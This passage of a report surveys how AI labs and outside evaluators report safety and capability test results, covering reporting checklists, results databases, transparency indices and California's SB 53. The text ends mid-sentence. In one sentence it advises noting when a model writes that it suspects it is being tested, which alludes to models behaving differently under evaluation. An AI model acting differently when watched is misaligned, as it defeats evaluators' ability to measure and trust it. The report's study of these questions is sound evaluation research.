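If a developer never ran or published the tests for one release, readers can't compare it with later releases from the reports alone. The Future of Life Institute found no reported tests for biological and chemical dangers for DeepSeek R1 in mid-2025, when Anthropic was reporting ten. If DeepSeek publishes thorough results for a future model, they will show how dangerous that model is, but not whether it is more dangerous than R1. An outside group could still run the missing tests on R1 because its weights are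 public, but only the developer can test a closed model that has been withdrawn.

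## What do reporting standards ask for, and do published reports meet them?

Since 2025, several groups have published reporting standards that list the details readers need to compare test results, such as the model version, settings and grading method. Two teams have checked how much of this information is public. One scored three model reports by hand, and the other used software to audit about 102,000 results.

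### STREAM's checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for the part of a model report that covers chemical and biological dangers. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Version 1 applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It leaves out red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. The team began with chemical and biological dangers partly because opinion on capability thresholds seemed closer to consensus there than for many other dangers, although the labs' thresholds still differ, as the comparison of CB-1 with High showed.

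| Group of criteria | What a report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the results that would suggest or rule out a worrying ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, how the grading criteria came about, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities |
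| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores and details of the people tested, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

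Some of the checklist's 28 items are alternatives. A report should describe either human graders or an automated one, and either a human baseline or the reason for not having one, so at most 23 items apply to a test with one kind of grader.

A rater gives full credit, partial credit or none for each criterion. Partial credit requires every detail that the scoring guide lists as a minimum, and full credit also requires all or most of a further list. A report can therefore contain several useful details and still get no credit for a criterion because it lacks one of the minimum ones.

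Labs have good reason to keep some details private, since a sample question about weapons could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a lab show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Raters can then count the details as reported.

STREAM measures how well a lab describes a test, so a badly designed test can still get full marks. It also does little to help readers follow a trend, because the checklist has no item for what the lab has changed since its last report or for how an older model performs under the new setup.

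### How three reports from 2025 measured up

Reed and colleagues, who had all worked on STREAM, used it to grade the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose labs that already described their chemical and biological tests better than most. Some companies had published no report for their leading model, or too little to grade.

For most tests, two raters marked each criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to resolve disagreements, deciding a few by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. Time was short for the Gemini report, so only one rater made the first assessment, but all three authors discussed it before settling the marks.

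| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench questions (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best results | 5 of 19 |

Different reports did well on different criteria. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report earned partial or full credit on at least one test, and for eight of those, at least one report earned full credit. A lab that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would therefore have done much better than any of the three did on any single test.

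Some of the gaps would have been easy to fill, because another lab had reported what was missing. All three labs used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, the test on which the answer format had hidden o3's progress. Google gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Without a human baseline, readers could see improvement but couldn't judge how worrying it was. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini did better than them on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, though, because they took a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

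No report earned any credit for the remaining seven criteria, which include a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and the evidence that would have led the lab to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that labs may hold back sample questions for security, or for fear that future models will train on them. Publishing one question with the pathogen's name removed would pose little risk of either kind. Elicitation methods may also be commercially valuable, and that obstacle to disclosure is harder to overcome without an outside body to vouch for the methods.

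The evidence criterion is the most demanding. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test, but not how it would combine results from several tests into a verdict. A lab may reasonably prefer to weigh all the evidence together, but it could still publish a rough list of results that would have raised its estimate of the risk, and revise the list later if it had good reason to.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so these marks show what labs did unprompted, not how well they follow the standard. Version 1 of STREAM still appears to be the latest, and nobody seems to have published marks for newer reports. OpenAI's card for Astra suggests that practice has improved in places, since it gives the number of questions, refusal counts and warning lines for its biology tests. The card is less thorough elsewhere, as complaints about its hallucination benchmark showed.

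### A shared format for results

STREAM is a checklist for people who write and read reports. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a data format and a public database for evaluation results, which labs, leaderboards and researchers publish in formats that computers can't easily combine. About 150 researchers commented on the design. The project belongs to the coalition of evaluation researchers that works with the UK government on reproducible benchmarks.

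For example, LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU because different evaluators used different software to run the test. The database keeps both scores, along with what is known about how each was produced.

Each record contains up to five blocks of information:

- **Source:** who published the result, and whether they also developed the model.
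- **Model:** its name, and the company or software that served it to the tester.
- **Settings:** for example temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.
- **Results:** the score, the metric, its range, and whether higher or lower is better.
- **Individual answers:** the model's response to each question, if the contributor has them.

Contributors can leave most fields empty, and the record then marks the information as missing. This lets the database include old results that a stricter standard would exclude. Converters translate output from three widely used testing programs, so people who use those programs don't have to fill in a form.

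The block on results prevents some mistakes that readers could make if they saw only a number. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Testers calculate it as exp(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction loss on the text and N is the text's length, which some count in words and others in tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. For Llama-2-7B on one standard text, the same total loss gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token or 8.79 per word. If someone compared a compressed version's per-token score of 6 with the original's per-word score, the compressed model would look better, although it is worse.

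Records of individual answers can show why two results differ. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen tests from HELM, a Stanford test suite, on three models and compared the results with the official records question by question. On WikiFact, about 92% of the scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the models' answers. They could not compare results on a test of matching product listings, because a change in the order of the data had led the same instructions to select different examples. On one reasoning test, the Pythia model's official answers were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. Someone who saw only the average scores could easily have mistaken the blank answers for a weakness of the model.

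The database also shows how seldom people record such details. In May 2026, it held more than 200,000 results in 31 formats. Averaged across formats, 96% of results included a link to the benchmark's data or source, but only 23% included the temperature and 27% included the platform that served the model. If every result counts equally, 98% lacked the platform, because the formats that supplied most of the results rarely included it.

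### From a benchmark's name to a particular score

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a website that combines these records with descriptions of benchmarks and models. The website's fields are based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with twelve people who run or use evaluations.

The site files each score under a path of up to five levels. The example below traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH".

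| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection of several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the test | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The full path shows that this score comes from one part of one version of the test. The site also stores the number of attempts behind a pass@k score, which would help distinguish one lab's pass@12 from another's pass@30. It can't distinguish results that differ only in details it doesn't record, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's "Cap%" scores on ExploitBench would probably end up on the same path.

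The site then adds four signals to help readers judge the results.

| Signal | What the site checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For tests of AI agents, it should also give the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run |
| Completeness | The average share filled in across 28 documentation fields for the benchmark |
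| Provenance | Whether the score comes from the developer, someone else or both, and which risks the benchmark relates to |
| Comparability | Whether scores on the same path differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, between setups or between reporters |

For comparability, the site divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the full range of the metric. On a test scored from 0 to 100, it flags any gap of more than five points. It doesn't give grades or rank developers, because Reuel and colleagues worried that a company might present good documentation as evidence of a good test.

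### What the audit of public results found

In June 2026 the site held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Reuel and colleagues sorted them into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one field for the reproducibility signal. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every combination involving an agent test lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

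In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields and developers 0.0%. But a field can be empty either because the developer never published the information or because the database didn't capture it, as when a lab gives its settings in a footnote and a contributor copies only the table. An average of exactly zero makes it likely that the database missed at least some published settings. The audit is therefore good evidence that scores rarely come with their settings, but weaker evidence about what labs disclose in their own reports.

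The signal is also easy to pass. A result can pass without mentioning reasoning effort, although Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how much reasoning effort can matter. So even the 3.5% of results that pass may be impossible to reproduce.

In the audit, the median benchmark had a documentation completeness score of 10.7%, equivalent to three fields out of 28. The median is low mostly because the site had found a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. Some of the benchmarks without a matching description may be well documented elsewhere.

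### Few second opinions, and many disagreements

The audit found that 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party, so readers cannot check most published scores against another party's result. The problem is less severe for popular tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 41% of the 401 models had results from at least two organisations, and GPT-5 had results from 19.

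Results from tests of AI agents were the least likely to have been checked by outsiders, with 15.1% coming only from the developer, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. This is unfortunate because agent tests have more settings that can change a score. The low figure for safety is less reassuring than it looks because it covers benchmarks in a public database, such as tests for toxic language, while many of the labs' most important tests for dangerous abilities are private.

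When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores often disagreed. In 94 of 181 such groups (52%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. For example, GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The audit also reports a disagreement rate of 7.2%, but that is a share of all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, most of which seem to have had no scores on a shared metric to compare.

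The 52% figure calls for some caution because the site applies the same five-point threshold to every test without accounting for chance. If two organisations test a model with a true accuracy of 80%, each on its own random sample of 200 questions, their scores will differ by more than five points about one time in five, even if they do everything else identically. With 2,000 questions each, that would almost never happen. The threshold can also miss differences that matter, such as a rise from 95% to 99%, which cuts errors by four-fifths.

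Some apparent disagreements may come from incorrectly matched names. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names and found that their software matched 98.3% of models correctly, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. The software can create a false disagreement by merging two different tests, or hide that a second organisation reported results on the same test by splitting it in two. In one of their examples, "Llama 3.2" scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one.

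The disagreements still matter. The gap between GPT-5's scores on MATH-500 is far too large to be due to chance, and a reader who found only one score would not have known that reported scores differed.

### Standards for outside evaluators

Outsiders who test models also need standards, because limited access or independence makes their results less useful. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include independent testing organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, helped to develop the standard and has adopted it. SecureBio describes it as covering five areas: access to the model, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods, and protection of sensitive information.

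SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters, so that it can measure the underlying abilities, and discloses which versions it received. If it considers its access too limited, it says so publicly. It accepts money from some companies to cover testing costs, but never on terms that depend on the results. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio withholds anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects the conclusions.

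These rules address a problem that STREAM doesn't, which is that a lab could describe its own test perfectly and still have an interest in the result. But SecureBio's protections also limit what it can share. It gives developers only summary scores, so that they can't identify particular tasks and train their models to do better on them. The Every Eval Ever database is most useful when it contains a model's answer to each question, which SecureBio keeps private. For dangerous subjects, keeping a test secret probably keeps it valid for longer, but it also means readers have to rely more on the tester.

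Audit Cards and EvalCards are smaller proposals that cover similar ground. McCaslin and colleagues describe Audit Cards as a record of the circumstances of an evaluation, including the tester's computing resources, access to data and arrangements for independent review. EvalCards is a separate project from Evaluation Cards, despite the similar name. Reuel and colleagues class Audit Cards and EvalCards as partial reporting frameworks, with neither a shared data format nor a tool for monitoring what people publish.

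Governments have concentrated on how to run tests. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency. The guide is voluntary and intended for developers, customers and outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report the results. NIST took comments until the end of March, and the guide still seems to be a draft.

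*Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It wrote the document for third-party evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading.

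Its most useful advice on comparability is to treat how a model produces answers separately from how testers grade them. The network wants every model graded the same way. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. OpenAI and its rivals have used different graders on some of the same tests, which goes against this advice.

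The network also recommends version numbers for tests, with a change from version 1 to version 2 marking a major redesign and smaller increments marking additions and corrections. If labs did this in their reports, readers could quickly spot many breaks in a series of scores. Evaluators should also record the reasoning effort, the provider, the number of trials, how their results were combined, and whether safeguards were on. If a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, evaluators should report that beside the score.

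The network suggests setting aside 20–30% of a test's questions for the final score, because testers who try out prompts on the same questions they use for that score can end up with a prompt that works unusually well on them. However, using fewer questions makes the final score less precise. The virology test that OpenAI ran on Astra had 322 questions, and a quarter of those is about 80. A score of 58% on 80 questions would have a margin of error of about 11 points, twice as wide as on the full test. The network describes these shares as a rule of thumb and accepts that the absolute number of questions matters more.

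The document leaves out tests of AI agents, tests of safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Much of its advice would apply to agents too, but the network refers readers elsewhere for the extra difficulties of testing them. Labs now rely heavily on agent tests to judge hacking and automated research, and these are the tests where their setups differ most.

The institutes haven't settled how much evaluators should publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for as much openness as possible by default, so that others can judge an evaluation and, where feasible, repeat it. Under the proposal, as UK AISI summarises it, evaluators would still withhold dangerous datasets and methods for getting past safeguards. UK AISI also lists how flexible report templates should be as an open question for the network. A strict template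 makes reports easier to compare but may not suit very different kinds of test.

### What a complete report can't settle

NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (August 2026) describes a group of people from organisations that test models for biological dangers in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs the group with the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. The group intends to produce a shared reporting template. Better reporting can't make results comparable by itself, so the group also intends to work out which conditions testers must hold constant for a valid comparison.

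NTI points out that readers can learn from a report whether two evaluators tested different systems or used different methods, but not whether those methods measure the same thing. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their tests of AAV capsid prediction in some detail, but more detail wouldn't make the two scores measure the same ability. To compare the models, someone would have to run both of them on both tests.

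The group also separates three kinds of evidence that reports often present together. Capability tests measure what a model can do, safeguard tests measure whether protections block harmful help, and uplift studies measure how much better people perform with the model. Because none of them measures biological risk directly, the planned template would have fields for assumptions, limitations and the decision the result should inform, as well as settings and scores.

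One planned exercise would give every participant the same finding and ask what they would do about safeguards and release. If they disagreed, the group could see whether they had read the evidence differently, assumed a different threat, or applied different thresholds. This would be a good test of whether common reporting leads to the same conclusions. But outsiders may not learn much about individual labs, because the group doesn't publish its membership and won't attribute remarks.

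### Shared fields and known adoption

The standards agree on a core of information about the model, its settings and the test, but agree less on the details needed to judge independence, change over time or the role of chance. A dash in the table means the summary of that standard doesn't list the field. The last column is based on SecureBio's account of AEF-1.

| Field | STREAM | Every Eval Ever | International network | AEF-1 |
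|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version or configuration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test version or changes to the test | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Prompts and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harness and tools | As part of elicitation | Yes | Mostly out of scope | Yes |
| Safeguards on or off | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Number of runs or attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Grading method | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
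| Uncertainty | Yes | Optional | Yes | – |
| Human baseline | Yes, or a reason for having none | – | Where useful | – |
| Tester's ties to the developer | – | Yes | – | Yes, including funding |
| Older model's score under the new setup | – | – | – | – |
| Intended users | Developers and reviewers | Anyone with results | Third-party evaluators | Independent evaluators |
| Known adoption by labs | Experts from labs advised on it; no public commitment is known | Includes labs' results, though others may have entered them | Not written for labs | Not written for labs; SecureBio has adopted it |

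## What do transparency indices measure, and do they agree?

A transparency index scores companies by how much they disclose. In 2025, xAI scored 14 out of 100 on one of the main indices and about 80% on another. IBM came first in one index and is absent from another. The indices count different things, and none was designed to measure whether two labs' test results are comparable.

### How the Stanford index works

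The best-known index is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and several other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, judging each company on one flagship model.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
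| Upstream: what goes into the model | 34 | Sources of licensed data, energy used in training, total cost | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Results of risk tests, overlap between training data and test questions, change log | 13.8 |
| Downstream: how people use the model | 36 | Number of users, government contracts, protection for whistleblowers | 17.8 |

The team asked 23 companies to write a report addressing every indicator. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team used public information and help from an AI search agent to write the reports for six others: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

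Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then received its scores and had a week to send a first reply, which often led to further emails and meetings. Companies could correct mistakes or disclose new information. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points at this stage, and AI21's rose by 19. Google finished only six points ahead of OpenAI, so the effort a company puts into its reply could easily change its rank.

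A developer can sometimes earn a point without revealing the fact in question. If it trains its model on another company's computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the company that knows. This is fair to the developer, but readers still don't get the energy figure.

### How much did transparency fall in 2025?

The average score on Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025 (rounded from 40.69). Stanford announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), but the team changed its method between editions, so the three averages aren't directly comparable.

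| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Who prepared the evidence | Index team | Companies | 7 companies, and the index team for the other 6 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same indicators and standard for awarding a point. The main change was that companies wrote their own reports, and on average they disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. AI21's score rose from 25 to 75 for the same model, Jurassic-2, while OpenAI's score for GPT-4 rose by one point. Much of the increase therefore came from companies answering the index's questions. This gave readers more information, but it doesn't mean that the companies' ordinary model reports had improved.

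The published scores for individual companies make it possible to separate some of the causes of the fall in 2025.

| Companies included | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those scored in each year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The change in which companies the index covers accounts for about 11 of the 17 points. The five that left averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined averaged 21.5 in 2025.

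Among the nine companies in both editions, Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, two-thirds of the group's combined fall. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. The team also switched from assessing Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, to assessing Medium 3, a closed model. Both changes probably lowered Mistral's score.

Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company can disclose facts that outsiders could never find, such as how it organises its staff. Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To test these explanations, the team compared scores on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Companies with their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others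 averaged 3.5. That gap is much smaller than the overall one, which suggests that who writes the report matters a great deal, although secrecy probably plays a part too.

The 1.9-point fall understates how much scores changed within that group. Five of the seven companies scored lower in 2025, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, which offset most of those losses. The group's median fell from 56 to 41.

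Some of that loss may come from stricter indicators. In 2024, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. A company that published the same description in both years could lose the point.

Wan and colleagues compared the same companies' disclosures over time, starting from the nine indicators that stayed the same. They found clear declines in disclosure. AI21 gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider. Meta had stated how many chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of computing. The team presents these as examples and doesn't calculate an average. An average of nine indicators wouldn't be very informative, since one changed answer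 would move a company's score by 11 percentage points.

Some companies clearly disclose less than they used to, but nobody has measured by how much. The 17-point figure is a poor estimate because most of it comes from changes in which companies the team scored. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, nevertheless cites the fall from 58 to 40 as evidence that companies "grew less transparent", without mentioning the new indicators.

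No 2026 edition of the transparency index seems to have come out by early December. The paper by Wan and colleagues appeared in a journal in 2026, so a citation with that date refers to the 2025 scores. Those scores cover models such as o3 and Grok 3, but not the system cards for Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

### How the AI Safety Index differs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how responsibly they develop AI, and disclosure is only part of that. The summer edition, published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence available by June 3.

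| Domain | Indicators | Best grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ |

The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Seven outside reviewers, mostly academics, then gave letter grades for the domains they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get an overall grade. Existential safety, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as information sharing, with ten.

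Expert judgement suits questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a company's plan for controlling very advanced AI is credible. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. Two reviewers who both gave a C+ would produce the same result as one who gave a B+ and one who gave a D+.

This index is better suited to following trends than Stanford's because 35 of its 37 indicators come from the previous edition, published in December 2025. The two new indicators cover military use of AI and companies' responses to major safety incidents. Coverage has grown since the first edition in 2024, which the institute says had six companies and seven reviewers. Mistral is the latest company added.

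Even with stable indicators, a grade can change for several reasons at once. xAI fell from a D to an F and from fourth place to seventh. In the same edition, it failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, a new reviewer joined the panel, and both new indicators were in a domain where xAI got an F. The published grades don't show how much each of these changes affected xAI's result. The institute acknowledges that when a company discloses little, it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety practice.

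The information-sharing domain is a poor substitute for a transparency score because it includes quite different questions, such as whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The indicator most relevant to comparing test results is in the risk assessment domain and covers how openly a company describes its elicitation methods.

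### Language models as graders

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses language models to do the scoring. For each topic, its software searches the web for a model's documentation and passes the results to three language models. Each labels the information "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

The three researchers also showed why such a search is useful. They examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A reader comparing even basic facts may have to search each card separately.

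The Atlas avoids one weakness of the Stanford index by treating every company the same way. It uses only public information, so a company can't raise its score by writing a special report. But its grading is harder to trust, partly because Mamirov and colleagues don't report a comparison with human graders. Wan and colleagues tested their search agent against human researchers on six companies. On average, the agent found more than the humans on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and experts had to check everything it found.

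The paper's scoring is also unclear. The text refers to 23 subsections, but the table of weights lists 36, and the paper doesn't include the number of points for a "mentioned" label. So the 80% for the leading companies is best read as a rough estimate.

### Which labs report the same safety tests?

In the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI took a simpler approach and checked whether developers had reported results on well-known public tests. It covered seven models and nine tests related to safety or responsible use, including BBQ for social bias, Cybench for hacking and SimpleQA for factual accuracy.

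Most of the table is empty. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the tests. GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 had no results on any of the tests. Most of these developers did report results on common tests of general ability, such as GPQA for science and SWE-bench Verified for programming.

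This count is closer to a measure of comparability than the other three indices, because readers can't compare two labs' scores on a test unless both labs publish them. But as Stanford HAI points out, an empty cell doesn't mean that a lab did no safety testing, since labs run many tests of their own. A lab may have had a good reason to drop a public test, as Anthropic did with Cybench after a perfect score. A lab also gets the same tick whether or not it ran the full test under standard conditions.

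### Why the rankings disagree

The table shows the companies that appear in at least two of the first three indices, plus IBM. A dash means that the index doesn't cover the company or that the paper's text gives no figure for it.

| Company | Stanford index, 2025 | Model scored by Stanford | AI Safety Index, 2026 | Atlas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Granite 3.3 | – | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | Claude 4 | C+ | About 80% |
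| Google | 41 | Gemini 2.5 | C | – |
| OpenAI | 35 | o3 | C | – |
| DeepSeek | 32 | DeepSeek-R1 | F | – |
| Meta | 31 | Llama 4 | D+ | About 80% |
| Alibaba | 26 | Qwen 3 | D− | – |
| Mistral | 18 | Medium 3 | F | – |
| xAI | 14 | Grok 3 | F | About 80% |

The Stanford index and the AI Safety Index rank companies similarly despite their different aims. For the eight companies that both cover, the rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 would mean no relation. Anthropic comes first in both, and Google and OpenAI take the next two places. The indices disagree most about DeepSeek, which ranks fourth of the eight in the Stanford index and seventh in the AI Safety Index. DeepSeek earned points in the Stanford index for describing its model's architecture and the hardware it used. Those disclosures count for little in the AI Safety Index, which covers safety practices,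 and DeepSeek had no published safety framework.

xAI's two scores are harder to reconcile. Mamirov and colleagues put much more weight on safety: 49% of their score covers critical risks, safety tests and mitigations. In the Stanford index, ten of the 100 points cover a model's risks and mitigations. But the difference in weights can't explain xAI's results by itself. xAI earned none of those ten points, so giving them more weight would have lowered its Stanford score.

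The choice of model probably explains more. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the November 2025 card for Grok 4.1. That card concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses, which carry a lot of weight in the Atlas. The paper doesn't specify which xAI models went into the average, so this explanation can't be confirmed.

Meta's scores suggest that the standard for giving credit also matters. Both teams assessed Llama 4, but Meta scored 31 in the Stanford index, even though it wrote its own report for it, and about 80% in the Atlas. The Atlas figure is an average that may include other Meta models, but an older model is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Wan and colleagues often require specific information, such as the code and prompts needed to repeat a test. In the Atlas, a language model decides whether the information on a broad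 topic is detailed enough.

A company can also score high on the Atlas despite large gaps in its disclosure. Training data, hardware, software and energy use together make up 20% of the score, so a company could disclose nothing on any of these and still reach 80%. On Stanford's index, it would lose most of the 34 upstream points.

IBM leads the Stanford index largely because it earned all 34 of those points. It disclosed, for example, that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies selling mainly to businesses have more reason to be open, because their customers take on some of the model's risks. IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure than the leading labs. The team found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford's AI institute has a partnership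 with IBM, and say it didn't affect the scores. IBM's full report is public, so readers can check the points themselves.

The Future of Life Institute chose companies for the AI Safety Index mainly by how capable their models were on a public leaderboard, and also considered their investment and region, so IBM's absence is not a judgement on its safety. Microsoft's position also varies between indices. It declined to take part in the 2025 Stanford index and the AI Safety Index doesn't cover it, but it is among the leaders in the Atlas.

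Rankings can change a lot even within one index, depending on which indicators are counted. On Stanford's ten points for risks and mitigations, IBM still leads with nine, but OpenAI rises from seventh overall to joint second with Anthropic, with seven points each, and Writer drops from second overall to sixth, with four. These scores are more useful than the totals for readers interested in safety testing.

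### What an index can tell a reader about comparability

An index can show whether companies have published the information needed for a comparison. In Stanford's 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 and IBM gave the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. Four companies published the results of risk tests when they released their models, and only IBM's were reproducible. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

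All 13 companies publish a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, have no published system for numbering and retiring versions of their models. A reader may therefore learn that a model has changed without being able to tell which version received an earlier score.

Companies can earn high totals while reporting different tests, so their results may not be comparable. IBM's risk evaluation reported results on the ATTAQ test, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaks of personal data, where higher is better. The disclosure is clear, but it doesn't show whether Granite is safer than Claude unless someone runs the same test on both. The results Wan and colleagues quote are also for Granite 3.0, although they scored Granite 3.3.

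Two companies can disclose similar information without their results being comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same score on 85 of Stanford's 100 indicators, one of the closest matches between major labs. Yet their results on hacking challenges weren't comparable in 2025, because the two companies allowed different numbers of attempts. The researchers score each company separately, so both can earn full credit for publishing such results. To measure comparability, researchers would have to score pairs of reports and check whether the evaluation setups matched.

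## Do disclosure laws make the reports more alike?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. Most of the same companies have signed a European Union code of practice under which they also report to a regulator. These rules have probably led labs to publish on time and cover more of the same dangers. But the rules don't specify which tests a lab must run or how to run them, so two reports can comply and still not be comparable.

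### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. They must publish a "transparency report" no later than the release of a new model. The research archive AGORA reproduces the statute in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

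Every such developer has to give seven basic facts: its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, including affiliated companies, must also summarise:

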